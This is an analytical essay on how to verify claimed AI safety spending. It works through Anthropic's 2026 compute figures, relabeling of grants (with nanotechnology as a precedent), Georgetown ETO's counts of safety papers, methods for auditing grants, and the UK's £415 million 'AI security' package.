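Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and up to $0.64 billion on free access to Claude, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. 6% of that is about $0.36 billion, compared with about $0.54 billion if the whole $8.95 billion had been research compute.

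| Period in 2026 | Compute included | Cost | 6% of cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| January to June | Everything | $8.95 billion | $0.54 billion |
| January to June | Training, research and internal use (low estimate) | $5.93 billion | $0.36 billion |
| July to September | Everything | $9.86 billion | $0.59 billion |
| January to September | Everything | $18.81 billion | $1.13 billion |

The nine-month cost is from CNN Chile, and subtracting the first half gives the third quarter. The accounts behind it are unaudited.

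According to these figures, Anthropic's training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of the year, so 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total. It could be less, because "internal use" includes any Claude use by employees who aren't doing research.

The calculation assumes that the sample week is representative of the first half of the year, though the week fell outside that period. If the average share from January to June was 4%, the $0.54 billion limit would fall to $0.36 billion, and if it was 10%, the limit would rise to $0.90 billion. The third quarter is a better match because it contains the week. Anthropic spent an average of $750 million a week on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so if spending in the sample week was average, safety compute that week cost at most about $45 million.

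Compute prices also vary, so if Anthropic measured its 6% in machine time, the share in dollars could be higher or lower. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than the same capacity under its long contracts. Suppose a company uses 50 machines at $1 each and 50 at $2, for a total of $150. Its safety researchers use six machines, which account for 4% of the spending if they are all $1 machines and 8% if they are all $2 machines.

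The ceiling also excludes salaries and covers only compute that Anthropic itself classed as safety, a category that leaves out work serving safety and capability equally. If a company had 300 safety staff who each cost $1 million a year (both invented numbers), their pay would add $150 million over six months. For a team that mainly reads transcripts, pay could easily exceed the cost of compute.

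### Tracing an estimate to its origin

"At most $0.54 billion, if one week is typical" could become "Anthropic spends half a billion dollars on safety" after two or three retellings. A reader of the later version couldn't tell that the number was an upper limit, or that someone had calculated it from a percentage in a blog post.

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely. The Indian Express reported in September that the draft prospectus gave a total of at least $518 billion. After the public filing, Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. A week later Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion. These totals could all be correct, because they describe different dates and treat minimum payments, maximum payments and leases differently. The apparent 73% increase in two months, from the first total to the last, therefore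 combines real growth with these differences.

These totals are at least traceable. Safety percentages may have no source, especially on websites written by a language model. Suppose a wiki of this kind claims that Anthropic "spends 15% of its budget on safety" and cites nothing. The analyst should look for the oldest page with the same number and check whether it defines "budget" or "safety". If that page also gives no source, the number has no value as evidence, however many sites repeat it.

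Readers can also use the accounts to check whether the 15% figure is plausible. Anthropic's operating expenses for January to September were $34.5 billion, so 15% would be about $5.2 billion. Safety compute could account for at most $1.1 billion of that if the July share was typical. The remaining $4.1 billion would have to be more than a quarter of the $15.7 billion that Anthropic spent on everything except compute and infrastructure, including salaries, marketing and the donation program, which is hard to believe unless safety is defined very broadly.

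### Looking for relabeled spending in a ledger

A ceiling can't show whether the spending below it is for new work. The study of Chinese tax breaks could distinguish new spending from relabeled spending because it used records of both the category firms wanted to inflate and the category they moved expenses from.

Doing this for AI safety would require each company's spending by project or team for several quarters before and after a change, with the old category names preserved. Suppose a company's quarterly safety budget rises from $30 million to $80 million in the same quarter that its "product quality" budget falls from $120 million to $80 million, while other budgets barely change. If the whole $40 million drop came from relabeling, relabeling explains 80% of the $50 million rise.

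That 80% is a maximum, because some people might really have moved to safety work. The economists who studied China had less trouble separating relabeling from real change, because a firm had no good reason to cut its other administrative costs exactly at a tax threshold. When an AI company moves engineers from product work to safety, product spending ought to fall, and the accounts look the same whether the engineers changed jobs or only titles. Anthropic's reassignments in 2026 would produce this pattern even if all of them were genuine.

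Project records could separate the two cases. If a team kept the same tasks and targets after the transfer, its budget counts as relabeled spending. An AI study would also need a measure of results, as the economists had with productivity. It could compare the same model's safety scores with and without a team's technique.

The statistical evidence would be weaker in any case. China's program covered many firms that all faced published thresholds, so the economists could compare firms just above a threshold with those just below it. There are only a few leading AI companies, and nothing happens to them when their safety share reaches 5% or 10%. A study would have to follow each company over time, which makes it easy to mistake an ordinary reorganization for relabeling. Even so, two years of consistent quarterly figures from one company would be more informative than anything the industry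 publishes now.

### What changes when investors can sue

A private AI company that exaggerates its safety budget in a blog post usually faces only bad publicity. The same exaggeration is much riskier in a US share offering. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use this defense.

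Buyers can't recover more than the offering price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an offer of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total. A lawsuit over a safety headcount would never get near that sum, because damages depend on how much the false statement caused the shares to fall. But the possibility of a lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to ask where each number came from.

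Investors have weaker protection against false statements made outside the filing. If they sue over a blog post, they generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But once a company's shares trade publicly, far more people can claim that such a post lost them money.

US regulators have already punished exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning to help choose investments, and the SEC found that it hadn't. The two firms paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying the findings. The settlements came under the rules for investment advisers and had nothing to do with safety, but they show that a company can get into trouble for a specific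 claim that a regulator can compare with what the firm has built. A claim to have 300 full-time safety researchers is just as checkable, but American courts usually treat statements like "We care deeply about safety" as too vague for an investor to rely on.

A misstatement also has to be important to a reasonable investor, and an error of $100 million in the safety budget might not be at a company with an expected value of up to $2 trillion. A company that claimed to have a safeguard it had never built would be at greater legal risk, particularly if an accident followed.

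A safety figure in a prospectus deserves more trust than the same figure in a press release, but investors are less likely to get one because the law lets companies publish no figure. The SEC also doesn't vouch for what companies file. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgment on its "accuracy or adequacy". Getting an explanation is also harder during an offering. When the Los Angeles Times sent Anthropic questions about the filing, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules.

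### Do AI rules ask for these figures?

The main AI laws concentrate on what developers do about risk and contain few requirements about how much they spend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing spending. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but they don't have to publish the amounts. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, but it doesn't require a safety budget or headcount.

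Voluntary scorecards have also left out safety staffing and spending. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers on 100 indicators, including the compute used to build a model and the wages of the people who labeled its training data, but none covered the number of people working on safety or their budget.

Legislators may have had good reasons for this. A required safety budget would reward companies for spending more whether or not the money reduced any risk, and like a minimum compute share, it would tempt them to relabel other work. A rule that required only disclosure, under a fixed definition, would tempt them less. Companies would still want to look good next to their rivals, so the rule would need some way to check their classifications.

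Regulators can sometimes get information that the public can't. The Indian Express reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand in October 2026 for information on consumer protection, data privacy and the safety and security of its products. An agency could use such a demand to get internal staffing or budget records. But agencies often keep what they receive confidential, so the public may not learn what an inquiry finds.

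### Putting evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's plan for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its records, could avoid some of these problems. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators on its own, while the rest of its plan to slow AI development depends on the whole industry taking part.

Anthropic intends the evaluators to monitor the measures it proposed in September. One of these, how it divides its compute, bears directly on safety resources. None covers safety staff or safety spending in dollars, so the evaluators could confirm the 6% without checking the headcount.

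Financial auditors check that a company spent what it says it spent on R&D, but they have no reason to ask whether a particular project made anyone safer. To verify a safety spending figure, someone would have to do both, starting from the payroll and the ledger and then reading what the projects were for.

Evaluators' findings are less credible if managers can choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end their contract, because the evaluators then have a reason to soften their criticism. In financial auditing, US rules for listed companies address this by having a committee of the board appoint the auditor. Anthropic could do something similar, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. That would make the evaluators somewhat more independent of the managers they check, though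 Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Control over publication matters just as much. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for its redactions to METR's October assessment, but a compute share and an error rate reveal very little. Before starting an assessment, evaluators could insist on the right to publish both figures.

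Outside evaluators could check a figure like the 6% without reading every project. Suppose they draw 100 random units of the compute that a company has labeled as safety, look at what each was used for, and decide that 20 were used for something else. The corrected share is 80% of 6%, or 4.8%. Allowing for sample size, the true figure is probably between 4.3% and 5.3%.

The evaluators would also have to sample the other 94% to look for missed safety work. If 2 out of 100 sampled units were safety work, that would add 1.9 percentage points, more than the 1.2 points they had just removed. But a sample of 100 is too small for a precise estimate, and the true addition could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.6 points. They would therefore need a much larger sample of the work not labeled as safety than of the work labeled as safety.

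## Checking academic grants and counts of safety papers

When the money goes to universities, outsiders can do much of this sampling themselves, because public funders publish a summary of each award and the researchers publish papers. But people also use those summaries and papers to count safety research, and the researchers who write them may have a reason to use the word "safety".

### Why a new label attracts old research

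Most research projects can be honestly described in more than one way. An engineer who studies how a drone's control software performs in winds absent from its training could call her work control theory, robotics, "distribution shift" (the machine learning term for conditions that differ from the training data) or AI safety. If a funder announces $20 million for AI safety, that label becomes more valuable than the others. Adopting it would take her a few days of rewriting, far less than the years it could take to change research topics.

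Reviewers can't easily notice this. They compare her proposal with others, but they don't see what she would have done without the grant, or the version of the same project that she sent to a robotics program last year. A proposal that continues her old work may even score better, because she already has results showing it is feasible.

O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* that addressing a funder's criteria well improves a scientist's chance of winning a grant, but that overdoing it can be counterproductive.

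The wording of grants seems to change more than the research does. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union health programs with those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In some programs, project descriptions had shifted toward applied research or whole populations, but the resulting publications still used much of the vocabulary of basic biomedicine. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) found a similar gap between projects and papers in computing-based research. "Grid", a term for networks of shared computers, was central to the titles of published papers but only moderately common in the titles of 341 funded projects. That comparison didn't follow the same researchers from grant to paper, so some of the gap may reflect different people.

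A count based on award text can also change without any change in the research. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), NIH uses software to assign each award to categories based on its text, and reports the totals to Congress. In 2025 NIH edited the summaries of some awards that kept their funding, and the official count of minority health research changed. A funder could presumably raise an AI safety total in the same way, by asking its grantees to mention safety in their summaries.

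### Would a safety questionnaire help?

In the comments on the 2022 LessWrong post on safetywashing, a researcher described one proposed remedy, a questionnaire in which authors would explain how their paper reduces the risk of human extinction from AI. They would attach it to any paper they claim has that effect.

Another commenter compared the questionnaires to the safety forms students had to fill in for experiments in psychology classes. Most students did what they had planned anyway and made the form fit just before the deadline. The commenter thought almost any AI paper could claim some distant link to extinction risk, so the questionnaires would mostly make researchers talk about safety when they had nothing to say.

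A defender of the idea replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, where critics can't examine them, and that a written answer at least gives critics something specific to attack. The defender also suggested requiring the form only when researchers already describe a paper as safety work or want safety money for it, so that the requirement wouldn't tempt others to start using the word "safety".

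The worry has some support from experience at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which asks every applicant to explain the "broader impacts" of a project. *Still funded, no longer counted* cites earlier research in which this requirement produced formulaic statements about participation in science. Such answers are a good reason not to count a completed form as safety research, though they don't prove that the requirement changed nothing. An auditor can use the form mainly to decide what to look for in the papers.

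### What happened with nanotechnology

Relabeling by grant applicants is much better documented in nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. The United States started a national nanotechnology program in 2001, and other countries followed. Eric Drexler, who popularized the term, soon complained that scientists were applying it to work they had been doing for decades.

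Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers’ Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, studied six anonymized research teams in Ireland, which also began funding nanotechnology in 2001. He interviewed each team's leader twice, spoke to junior researchers and funding officials, and read more than 2,000 pages of documents on the wider policy. He also collected researchers' CVs and tracked the team leaders' publications, including their use of "nano", in most cases from 1991 to 2011.

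| Team | What happened to its organization and research | Use of "nano" in publications |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Combined two existing groups and moved into the toxicity of nanoparticles | Heavy |
| Beta | Built a new laboratory for nanomaterials and living cells | Heavy |
| Gamma | Joined a nanotechnology center but kept its research direction | Adopted late |
| Delta | Kept its organization and research direction | Adopted late, then increasing |
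| Epsilon | Kept both | Rare |
| Omega | Kept both | Rare |

A keyword search would therefore have found four nanotechnology teams, although all six worked at or near the nanoscale and only two had changed what they studied. That count would have understated how much nanotechnology research Ireland had and overstated how much the funding had changed what teams studied.

A research team can redescribe its work with little effort. Gamma runs computer simulations of atoms, and Battard mentions that it could adapt its work to solar energy to suit a call for funding from Saudi Arabia. Epsilon's team studied layers a few nanometers thick, but its leader told Battard that he didn't care whether people thought of him as a nanotechnologist.

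Alpha is a reason to be less cynical. Its leader had long thought of nanotechnology as a "bandwagon" and a way to win grants, and only later decided there was more to it. By then the money had paid for equipment and for young scientists who started their careers in the new area. Battard concludes that funders changed laboratories and equipment more easily than they changed how scientists thought about their disciplines.

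Because the six teams were chosen for contrast, they can't be used to infer that a third of grants change research or that a third go to relabeled work. The thesis is better evidence that both happen under the same funding program, and that researchers can tell them apart using interviews and publication records.

Broader research on nanotechnology is consistent with this. *The ennobling unity of science and technology*, a history of the US Department of Energy's basic research office in the 1990s, describes "nanotechnology" as one of several equally valid terms that scientists offered for recasting materials science. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a nanoscientist considered what his colleagues would do if the word began to doom their applications. He first thought they would relabel their work again and carry on, though he then qualified that answer.

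*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) follows five groups involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. *Categorizing a Field* (Grodal, 2009), an abstract for a talk on the research, lists 77 interviews, 25 direct observations and 12,774 articles as its data. Futurists and government officials at first defined the field broadly, which brought in more money and attention. The money attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service firms that claimed to belong to the field. The founders then began to feel that they were losing their identity and their access to funds, so they narrowed the definition.

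Drexler was a futurist himself, so his complaint about relabeling was partly about who was getting the money. People who say a safety grant went to "fake" safety research may also want that grant for their own work. They could still be right, but an analyst should read the award before accepting their claim.

### A safety grant program to test

The best place to look for the same behavior in AI is probably Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a program NSF ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million per project.

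NSF tried to keep relabeled work out. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. This rule is close to the capability test that Ren and colleagues later applied to benchmarks. Applicants also had to state in plain English what they meant by safety, specify the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. NSF returned proposals without review if they were missing a required section.

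These rules were stricter than most, but reviewers had only the proposal to judge by. An applicant whose old project already fitted the rules could meet them by describing it under the right headings.

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Judging by NSF's summaries, most were recognizably about safety. A University of Virginia team planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then fix the software. A Princeton project would monitor robots and step in when they were about to do something dangerous. Only a few summaries, including those for the Harvard and UCLA projects, clearly concern systems that generate text or other content. A funder who worries about such systems escaping human control might count two or three of the 11 as safety work, while a safety engineer could easily count all of them.

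No published study seems to have compared the grant winners' earlier papers with the work NSF paid for, so it is unclear whether the grants changed anyone's research. Some continuity is likely, because several summaries describe long-standing problems in robotics and control engineering. One University of Pennsylvania project relied on researchers who were already experts in reinforcement learning and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves correctly). Continuity wouldn't count against the winners if they were working on safety before the program began, because the grant would then have paid for more safety work.

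The winners' descriptions don't help much in judging whether the work is new. The university's GRASP Laboratory, whose members won two of the 11 awards, called one of the projects a "novel approach" to the program's goal. Any winner would make that claim, because funders rarely pay for work they think has already been done.

Award abstracts can also borrow phrases from the funding call, which makes them weaker evidence of safety work. The call covers systems that are "robust to extreme events" and ways of monitoring them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". One NSF award abstract uses the first phrase once and the second twice. The project may be excellent, but software that sorts abstracts could label it as safety work because of those phrases alone.

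### How Georgetown counts safety papers

The most widely quoted count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET at Georgetown University. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with "minimal adverse side effects". The definition includes alignment, bias, explainability and robustness, including resistance to malicious inputs, which NSF's program excluded. It excludes general improvements in accuracy, most privacy research and theoretical arguments about what fairness means. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and warns readers with narrower concerns that its numbers may cover a different body of research.

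ETO's *Documentation* explains how it applied the definition to a database of more than 280 million articles. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly matches for keywords, phrases and dates, and used them to provisionally label a larger set that included 15,000 articles nobody had read. ETO trained a statistical model on those labels and tested it against the staff's judgments.

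The model had a precision of 73.1%, which means that staff agreed with about 73 of every 100 safety labels it gave. Its recall was 79.8%, the share of the staff's safety articles that it found. The number of real safety articles in a count is therefore

$$N_{\text{true}} = N_{\text{labeled}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If the model labels 30,000 articles, about 21,900 of those labels are right and 8,100 are wrong, and the model misses about 5,500 articles it should have labeled. The true total is about 27,500, so the errors nearly cancel in the total even though more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. They don't cancel when someone uses the labels to pick out individual papers or authors. The precision could also be lower in practice, because ETO drew some of its test articles from conferences and workshops where safety papers are unusually common.

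ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor also reported that about 5% of the 172,621 AI papers with American authors from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with about 1% of Chinese AI papers. These figures are now out of date, and ETO has updated its data at least twice.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of all AI research | Share with US authors | Share with Chinese authors |
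|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | not given | 21% | 12% |

The middle row is from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The last row is from the latest country tables in ETO's *AI safety*, which list 11,829 articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Dividing either number by that country's percentage gives a world total of about 56,000 articles.

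The two kinds of national percentage are easy to confuse. Semafor's 5% is the share of American AI research that was about safety, while the 40%, 30% and 21% are the American share of the world's safety research.

The fall from 40% to 21% also looks too large to be real. The percentages imply about 12,000 American articles in the first period and 13,500 in the second, but ETO lists only 11,829 for the third. The third period replaces 2018 with 2024, and ETO says that annual American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the total should have risen. ETO's data or methods must therefore have changed between editions. An analyst can quote any one row but shouldn't treat the table as a trend.

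Semafor reports that CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund NSF's program. ETO's broad definition makes the share of safety research larger, so there is no sign that this funding tilted the result toward the low figure that a funder wanting more safety research might prefer.

### Do the papers match the people?

Dividing a count of papers by a count of people is a quick way to check whether both counts cover the same field. One estimate for 2022 put the number of technical AI safety researchers worldwide at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE).

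ETO's 30,000 articles cover six calendar years, 2017 to 2022, which gives an average of 5,000 a year, or about 17 for each full-time researcher. People sometimes count the period as five years, which raises the average to 6,000 a year, or 20 each. Both averages are too low for 2022 because output grew over the period. ETO says it grew by 315%, and if growth was steady, about 9,000 articles appeared in 2022, or 30 per researcher.

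Most papers also have several authors. If the average were four, each of the 300 researchers would have had to co-author 120 papers in a year.

An estimated 300 full-time researchers couldn't write 9,000 papers a year, so the two counts must describe different populations. If a full-time researcher produces the equivalent of two whole papers a year, 9,000 papers would need about 4,500 FTE, 15 times the estimate. The other authors presumably work on bias, explainability or robust image recognition, and many of them wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers. Both counts could be right, but it is a mistake to combine them, for example by saying that 300 people produce 2% of all AI research.

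A narrower count of papers is much closer to the narrow count of people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to sort 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. It categorized truthfulness, reliability, explainability and fairness separately from safety, and found 2,328 safety papers over the eight years. ETO's count implies about that many in a single quarter of 2022. This count, unlike ETO's, leaves out journals, workshops and papers that appeared only online.

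In the conference data, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 share is about four times ETO's 2% despite a narrower definition of safety papers, partly because it is a share of papers accepted at three conferences rather than of all AI research.

Much of that growth came from people with no visible connection to the organized field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organization or funder on the project's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the project could check were. Some of the other 804 probably have links the search missed, since the project estimates it overlooked about 10% of affiliations.

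This pattern would appear if researchers elsewhere had relabeled their work with a fashionable word, but also if AI safety had become a normal subject that ordinary academics want to study. A model that reads only titles and abstracts can't distinguish the two, but the authors' earlier papers might show which happened.

### A blind audit of grants

An auditor can combine these methods to find out how much of a grant program pays for safety research and how much of that research is new. This takes two readers who know the field and a third person to prepare the material.

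1. Write down a definition of safety research before reading any awards. ETO's works for a broad count and NSF's rules for a stricter one.
2. Draw a random sample of awards, and mix in a similar number from a general computer science program so that the readers can't assume everything is about safety.
3. Hide the program's name and any wording copied from its call. NSF told SLES applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:", which would give the answer away.
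4. Have both readers classify every abstract without consulting each other, and publish how often they agreed before they settle their differences.
5. Collect each team's papers from the three years before the grant and the three years after it. Remove the dates, shuffle the papers, and have the readers record the problem, the methods and what each experiment measured.

The simple agreement rate in step 4 can flatter the readers, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

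$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often the readers agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

When ETO had other researchers independently check 256 of its articles, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. If both sides had labeled half the articles as safety, chance would have produced 50% agreement and kappa would be 0.5. If both had labeled a fifth of them as safety, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.22. So an auditor should publish the full table of yes and no answers along with the percentage.

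Suppose two readers audit 40 awards labeled as safety. Both call 26 of them safety and 8 not safety. They disagree about the other 6, and each reader calls 3 of those safety. They agree on 85% of the awards, and kappa is 0.62. After discussion they settle on 29 safety awards, or 72.5%. With a sample of 40, the true share in a large program is probably between 57% and 84%.

The auditor then uses the teams' earlier papers to sort those 29 awards. In this invented case, 13 teams were already publishing safety research under that name, 9 took up a new problem after the grant, and 7 continued the same work under a new label. All 29 count as safety research, including the 7, because the readers judged the work without seeing the label. But only 9 of the 40 awards, or 22.5%, clearly moved a team into safety. Awards differ in size, so an auditor calculating the share of money should weight each one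 by its budget.

Earlier papers are an imperfect guide because authors adjust their vocabulary in papers too. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined how economists reacted when American politicians began scrutinizing research that contained "flagged words". Economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money used those words less than economists elsewhere did, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, and their output didn't fall relative to that of the other economists. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis classified authors only by their own university, so it may be modest. If researchers drop words that might lose them funding, they can also add words that might attract it. In step 5, the readers therefore record what each team did and measured, which is harder to change than vocabulary.

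Researchers who turn to safety after getting a grant might have done so without it. An auditor can check the papers of similar researchers who didn't get one. If those researchers turned to safety at the same rate, the program probably followed a trend that was already under way.

NSF's first round funded only 11 teams, so it is possible to audit all of them. Some of their main papers may not be out yet, because the projects could last up to three or four years depending on their size. But the teams' papers from before 2023 are public, and reading them would at least show which teams were working on safety before NSF offered to fund it.

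## Checking government safety programmes and budgets

A grant program like NSF's is usually one line in a much larger government total. Other lines come from the budgets of safety institutes, from general research funding and from industrial policy, the support a government gives its own companies. A minister can put them all under one heading, so a reader who wants to know how much is for safety has to take the total apart again:

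1. List every line with its amount and the years it covers.
2. Find out what each line buys, whatever its heading.
3. Remove any line that is already part of another one.
4. Separate new money from money the government announced earlier.
5. Look under other headings for safety work that the total leaves out.

The UK publishes enough detail to try all five.

### The UK's £415 million for "AI security"

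On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the UK government set out new spending on AI. The finance ministry's press release, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), has these lines under the heading "AI Security":

| Line | £ million | What the money buys |
|---|---:|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing of AI systems, research on their risks, technical standards |
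| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | AI that detects and tracks biological threats |
| Rest of the biosecurity initiative | 65 | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents that defend against cyberattacks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that look for weak points in critical infrastructure |
| Total | 415 | |

Only the institute's £120 million, or 29% of the total, is mainly for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems themselves. Most of the rest is for using AI to protect other things, such as computer networks or public health through disease surveillance, which would be useful even if AI didn't exist.

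The two purposes do overlap, because attackers can use AI too. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A center that finds such flaws before attackers do would reduce the harm from AI without changing how any model behaves. But "£415 million for AI safety" would still be a misleading headline. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, described the plans as more funding for "artificial intelligence safety".

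*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, gives a total of "£415m+" for the four security initiatives and more than £700 million for the whole AI package. techUK's chief executive had earlier called it a "£600m+ package" in the Treasury's press release. Both package totals are right, because techUK's later list includes £80 million that is not in the Treasury's £621 million. Of that, £60 million is for a fund the Treasury left out and £20 million is additional money for government purchases of new technology. None of the £80 million was for AI security.

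OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits aren't government money, and including them would raise the figure from £415 million to £615 million.

The cyber lines are the easiest to count twice. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), a trade magazine's summary, mentions £154 million to strengthen cyber defenses. That figure could well include the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability center, which together cost £130 million. If it does, adding the £154 million to the £415 million counts the £130 million twice.

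The same summary lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This funding is closer to AI safety than most of the £415 million, but it isn't in that total. The Treasury's industrial policy lines also contain some safety work. One, £60 million for buying new technology from British companies, covers "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as health care.

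According to techUK, the AI security and cyber money is new, but the Budget "repackages existing money" for quantum technology. The association had lobbied for more funding for the institute, so it had reason to be pleased. Its claim about AI security is more credible because it pointed out the repackaging in another field it cares about.

### The AI Security Institute's budget

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

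According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, that £240 million is part of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for computing power and up to £500 million of support for British AI companies. Adding the two figures would count the £240 million twice, and describing the whole £2 billion as safety money would overstate the institute's share more than eightfold.

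The planned budget falls 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, though DSIT describes the later amounts as enough to maintain current operations. A flat budget also shrinks in real terms, and with inflation of 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy only what £56.5 million buys in the first year. The department warns that it may move money between years and programmes, and that actual spending may differ from these figures.

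The Treasury gave no period for the extra £120 million. It would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over three years, or to £84 million if spread over five.

The New York Times gave a third total in May 2026, when it reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The article also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The £360 million presumably includes earlier years, so an analyst shouldn't add the £240 million or the £120 million to it. Those two sums also add up to £360 million, but that doesn't explain the figure, because the government announced the £120 million five months after the article.

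Readers also can't infer the number of staff from the budget. £60 million a year for 100 people is £600,000 each, far more than a civil service salary. Testing large models takes a lot of computing power, and the AI Security Institute also reports more than £15 million in grant funding. If a university lists one of those grants as its own safety funding, adding the two figures counts the same money twice.

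General research money is much harder to divide into safety and other work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Its strategy includes explainable AI, which Georgetown's ETO would count as safety research, and systems that keep a human in the loop. But it also includes edge computing, which means running AI on local devices instead of in data centers, and few people would call that safety. If 2% of the money went to safety, that would be £32 million, and 10% would be £160 million. Both percentages are guesses, and the £128 million difference between the two amounts is larger than the institute's new £120 million. Until UKRI publishes a list of projects, it's better to record the amount as unknown than to choose a percentage.

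### What the UK counts as "AI assurance"

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms with 12,572 employees supply "AI assurance" in the UK, which is far more people than any count of AI safety researchers. The department uses "AI assurance" to mean tools and techniques that measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is.

The definition of assurance can cover work that different industries describe in different terms. Researchers working for DSIT interviewed 30 senior business leaders and found that people in the self-driving vehicle industry tended to say "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI". One interviewee from the vehicle industry asked, "what does 'safe' actually mean?" Recruiters were more familiar with "ethical AI", while financial firms preferred "AI risk management" and "AI governance".

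A category this wide can easily include work that existed before the label. Vehicle companies tested their products for safety before there was an AI assurance market, and banks have long had risk departments. An engineer who has always checked whether a product works may now be described as doing "assurance" in the same job. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing and only 35% with red teaming.

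The 524 firms fall into four groups:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---:|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialized assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

Specialists make up only 16% of the firms, and they produce about £0.36 billion of the sector's £1.01 billion in economic value. The firms' products and services range from technical testing tools to consulting, training and help with procedures.

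Frontier Economics, the consultancy that made the estimate, must have counted only the staff it attributed to assurance, at least at the 215 firms that are neither specialists nor AI developers. Specialists and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce, or about 12,070 people, which leaves roughly 500 for the other 215 firms, a little over two each. That is far too few to be everyone who works at a diversified company.

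The developers matter more, because specialists and developers together average 39 people per firm. A developer with 200 employees, five of whom test its products, could add either 200 or five to the total, depending on whether all its staff are counted or only the testers. This choice could change the total by thousands. Frontier Economics' summary, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, covers the market's value and growth but not how the consultancy divides a developer's staff between assurance and other work.

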